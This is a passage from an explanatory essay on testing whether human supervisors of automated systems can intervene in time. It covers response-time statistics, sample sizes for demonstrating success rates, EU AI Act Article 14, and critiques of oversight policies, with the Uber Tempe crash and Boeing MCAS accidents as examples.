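On a bell curve, about 17% of values lie more than 0.94 standard deviations above the mean, so about one supervisor in six would intervene too late.

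| Time allowed | Share who respond too late |
|---|---|
| 2.8 s (the mean) | 40% |
| 4.0 s | 17% |
| 5.7 s | 5% |
| 8.0 s | 1% |
| 11.7 s | 0.1% |

To cover 99% of responses, the designer needs to allow about 8 seconds, because 2.5 × e^(0.5 × 2.33) is roughly 8.0. This is twice the original allowance and more than three times the median.

Two groups with the same median response time can differ greatly in how often they respond too late. With a median of 2.5 seconds and a 4-second allowance, about 6% of responses are late if σ is 0.3 and about 25% if σ is 0.7. Cutting the median to 2 seconds while leaving σ at 0.5 would lower the late share to about 8%, so making responses more consistent can help more than making them faster.

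The calculation also assumes that everyone responds eventually. If 5% of supervisors never notice the fault, the total failure rate rises from 17% to about 21%. The tester must count these people as failures instead of leaving them out of the average.

Pooling first and later faults can be just as misleading. If the median response time to a first fault is 3.5 seconds and σ is still 0.5, nearly 40% of first responses will miss the 4-second limit. If each person then faces nine later faults and 17% of those responses miss the limit, the overall miss rate is only about 20%. A designer using that figure would expect about half as many failures as will occur when a fault surprises the supervisor.

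### How many trials are enough

Suppose a company wants to show that at least 99% of supervisors respond in time. If the true rate were exactly 99%, the probability of n successes in a row would be 0.99^n. To claim 95% confidence, the company needs enough trials to make such a run unlikely at any rate below 99%:

0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1

It therefore needs 299 independent trials without a single failure. The requirement grows quickly with the success rate.

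| Success rate to show with 95% confidence | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

Many of the studies described earlier had 20 or fewer participants. If all 20 people in a test respond in time, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

The company would also be unwise to plan for exactly 299 trials. Even if 99.5% of its supervisors respond in time, which is better than it needs to show, it has only about a 22% chance of completing all 299 without a failure. It can allow one failure if it decides beforehand to run 473 trials, or two failures if it decides on 628. It cannot run 299 and then, after a failure, keep adding trials until the result looks acceptable, because that gives a poor system repeated chances to pass.

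"Independent" is the most demanding part of the requirement. Testing 30 people ten times each produces 300 trials, but someone who is slow once is likely to be slow again. Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect:

effective trials = total trials ÷ (1 + (trials per person − 1) × correlation)

If the correlation between one person's results is 0.35, the 300 trials provide only about as much information as 72 independent trials. Even with no failures, they would be enough to demonstrate a success rate of only about 96%, not 99%. Only 30 of the trials would test how a person responds to their first fault.

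If every trial has to be a first fault after a two-hour watch, 299 trials take about 600 hours of supervisors' time. A quicker method is to time perhaps 50 people, estimate the median and σ, and calculate how many would exceed the limit. But this relies on the log-normal curve being accurate for the slowest responses, where 50 people provide hardly any data. The response times of supervisors who are distracted, for example by television, don't fit such a curve. The quicker method is good for finding designs that clearly fail, but much less useful for proving that a dangerous machine is safe enough.

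A company that cannot run the larger test can still use a supervisor, but it should not claim a success rate it has not shown. It could also rely less on the supervisor by using automatic limits. If the limits stop 90% of harmful faults and supervisors catch 90% of the rest in time, 99% are stopped overall, and showing the supervisors' 90% rate takes only 29 trials without a failure. Those trials must use faults that get past the limits, since these may be the hardest to recognise.

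### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

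These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that entered into force that July postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 14 does not cover every automated system that a person might supervise. The Act exempts military systems, so it places no duty on the designers of the drone swarm. Cars and aircraft mostly fall under separate legislation, and officials must take the Act's requirements into account when they update that legislation.

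The article lists what supervisors must be able to do, in so far as this is appropriate and proportionate. Each item suggests a test.

| Supervisors must be able to | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies | Insert faults and count how many they notice and describe correctly |
| Remain aware that they may rely on it too much | Compare their decisions on the same cases with and without its wrong recommendations |
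| Interpret its output correctly | Ask what an output means and what would change it |
| Disregard or reverse its output | Insert wrong outputs among correct ones and count how many of each they reject |
| Intervene or stop it safely | Time the whole intervention and compare it with the time budget |

The second test goes further than the wording requires. People can know that they tend to trust software too much and still do it, so a training session and a quiz might meet the requirement without changing anyone's decisions.

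Article 14 sets no maximum intervention time and no minimum success rate. Baum and Laux read its requirement that people oversee systems "effectively" to mean that supervisors must be prepared and have a real capacity to intervene, so someone who approves everything by habit would not count. They also acknowledge that it is hard to say how much risk a supervisor has to remove when nobody has defined "safe enough". A regulator could start by requiring providers to state the time they allow for intervention and the success rate they rely on, with evidence for both. An inspector could then check these claims even before anyone agreed on a universal threshold.

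*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2026) explains that checklists take little effort but may fail to show whether oversight works, while realistic experiments take a lot of effort and their results apply only to the setting tested. One compromise would be to use a checklist for every system and add experiments for those where a late intervention could lead to serious or irreversible harm.

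Baum and Laux argue that oversight in this sense always means being able to correct a process that would otherwise run by itself. That fits most of Article 14, but the article also requires human approval before action in one case. For certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. A test of this rule should check whether the second person examines the match or simply agrees with the first. If each person independently accepts 10% of false matches, both will accept 1% of them, but if the second always copies the first, both will accept 10%.

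### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum and colleagues (2024) offer a more general standard in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and argue that it is effective only if the supervisor has enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to knowledge about the situation, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role.

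The accidents show why meeting most of these conditions is not enough. The crew of Lion Air flight 610 had switches that would have stopped MCAS and every reason to use them, but lacked the knowledge to do so. The Ethiopian crew knew which switches to use, but by then the switches did not give them enough control of the aircraft. In Tempe, the supervisor could have seen the pedestrian by looking up and could have taken control at any time, but she was not paying attention to the job, which comes under the last two conditions.

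Sterz and colleagues group what helps or hinders a supervisor into the system's technical design, the individual, and the working environment. This is useful after a failed test, because a late response may call for a better display, more training or shorter shifts, depending on its cause. But words such as "enough" and "suitable" don't set a threshold. Timing also has to be part of both power and knowledge, since a stop button gives a supervisor no useful power over a harm that has already happened.

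The procedure above measures knowledge and power better than intentions. People who know a test is possible may be more conscientious than usual, especially if a manager will see the results. Companies can partly make up for this by sampling ordinary shifts, as Uber could have done with its cabin videos. Constant surveillance might discourage people from taking the job or from reporting their own mistakes, so companies should sample mainly to find out whether the arrangement works.

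### Do supervisors legitimise unsafe systems?

Some critics think a supervisor can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argues that people are generally unable to do what these policies expect of them, so the policies give a false sense of security. This makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, and for vendors and agencies to avoid responsibility for them.

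Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) is about who gets blamed after an accident. Elish compares the nearest human to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. This person is a "moral crumple zone" who protects the technology and its makers by absorbing the blame, despite having limited control over the system.

The Tempe crash fits Elish's description in some ways. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable for the death. The supervisor was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, although it listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its staff as contributing factors. But the supervisor had far more control than Elish's term suggests, since she could have braked at any time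 and was watching a show instead. One can hold her responsible for that and still think Uber should have expected some of its supervisors to be distracted.

Defenders of oversight can accept much of this criticism but reply that it applies to supervisors who are untested or poorly supported. Baum and Laux suggest dividing oversight into layers, in which one person watches individual decisions while others review patterns and check legal compliance. If the person watching individual decisions is too involved in the work to judge it independently, someone in another layer may still be able to.

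After the crash, Uber made changes that might support supervisors better. It put two people in each car, introduced at least three weeks of training for new staff, and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. When the driver looked away for several seconds, a camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a manager. Uber also changed the software, and in a simulation of the crash the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

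The NTSB said that the changes to staffing and monitoring began to address the problems. It did not report tests of how often the new teams would catch an unexpected fault, so the changes show that the company tried to improve supervision but not whether it succeeded. Adding a second supervisor may also help less than it would if the two made mistakes independently. If each were late 17% of the time and their delays were unrelated, both would be late only 3% of the time. But if both trust the car for the same reason, they may well make the same mistake, so the company should test the two supervisors together.

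Green's own proposal is closer to this reply than his criticism is. He would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that any planned human oversight will work, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review. Measuring oversight could provide the evidence but not the justification. Even if a test showed that officials catch 99% of an algorithm's errors, the agency would still have to show that the government should use an algorithm for that kind of decision.

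Test results could also make blame fairer if investigators can see them. If a company's own trials showed that one supervisor in six would respond too late, the company could hardly blame the next late response on one person's negligence.
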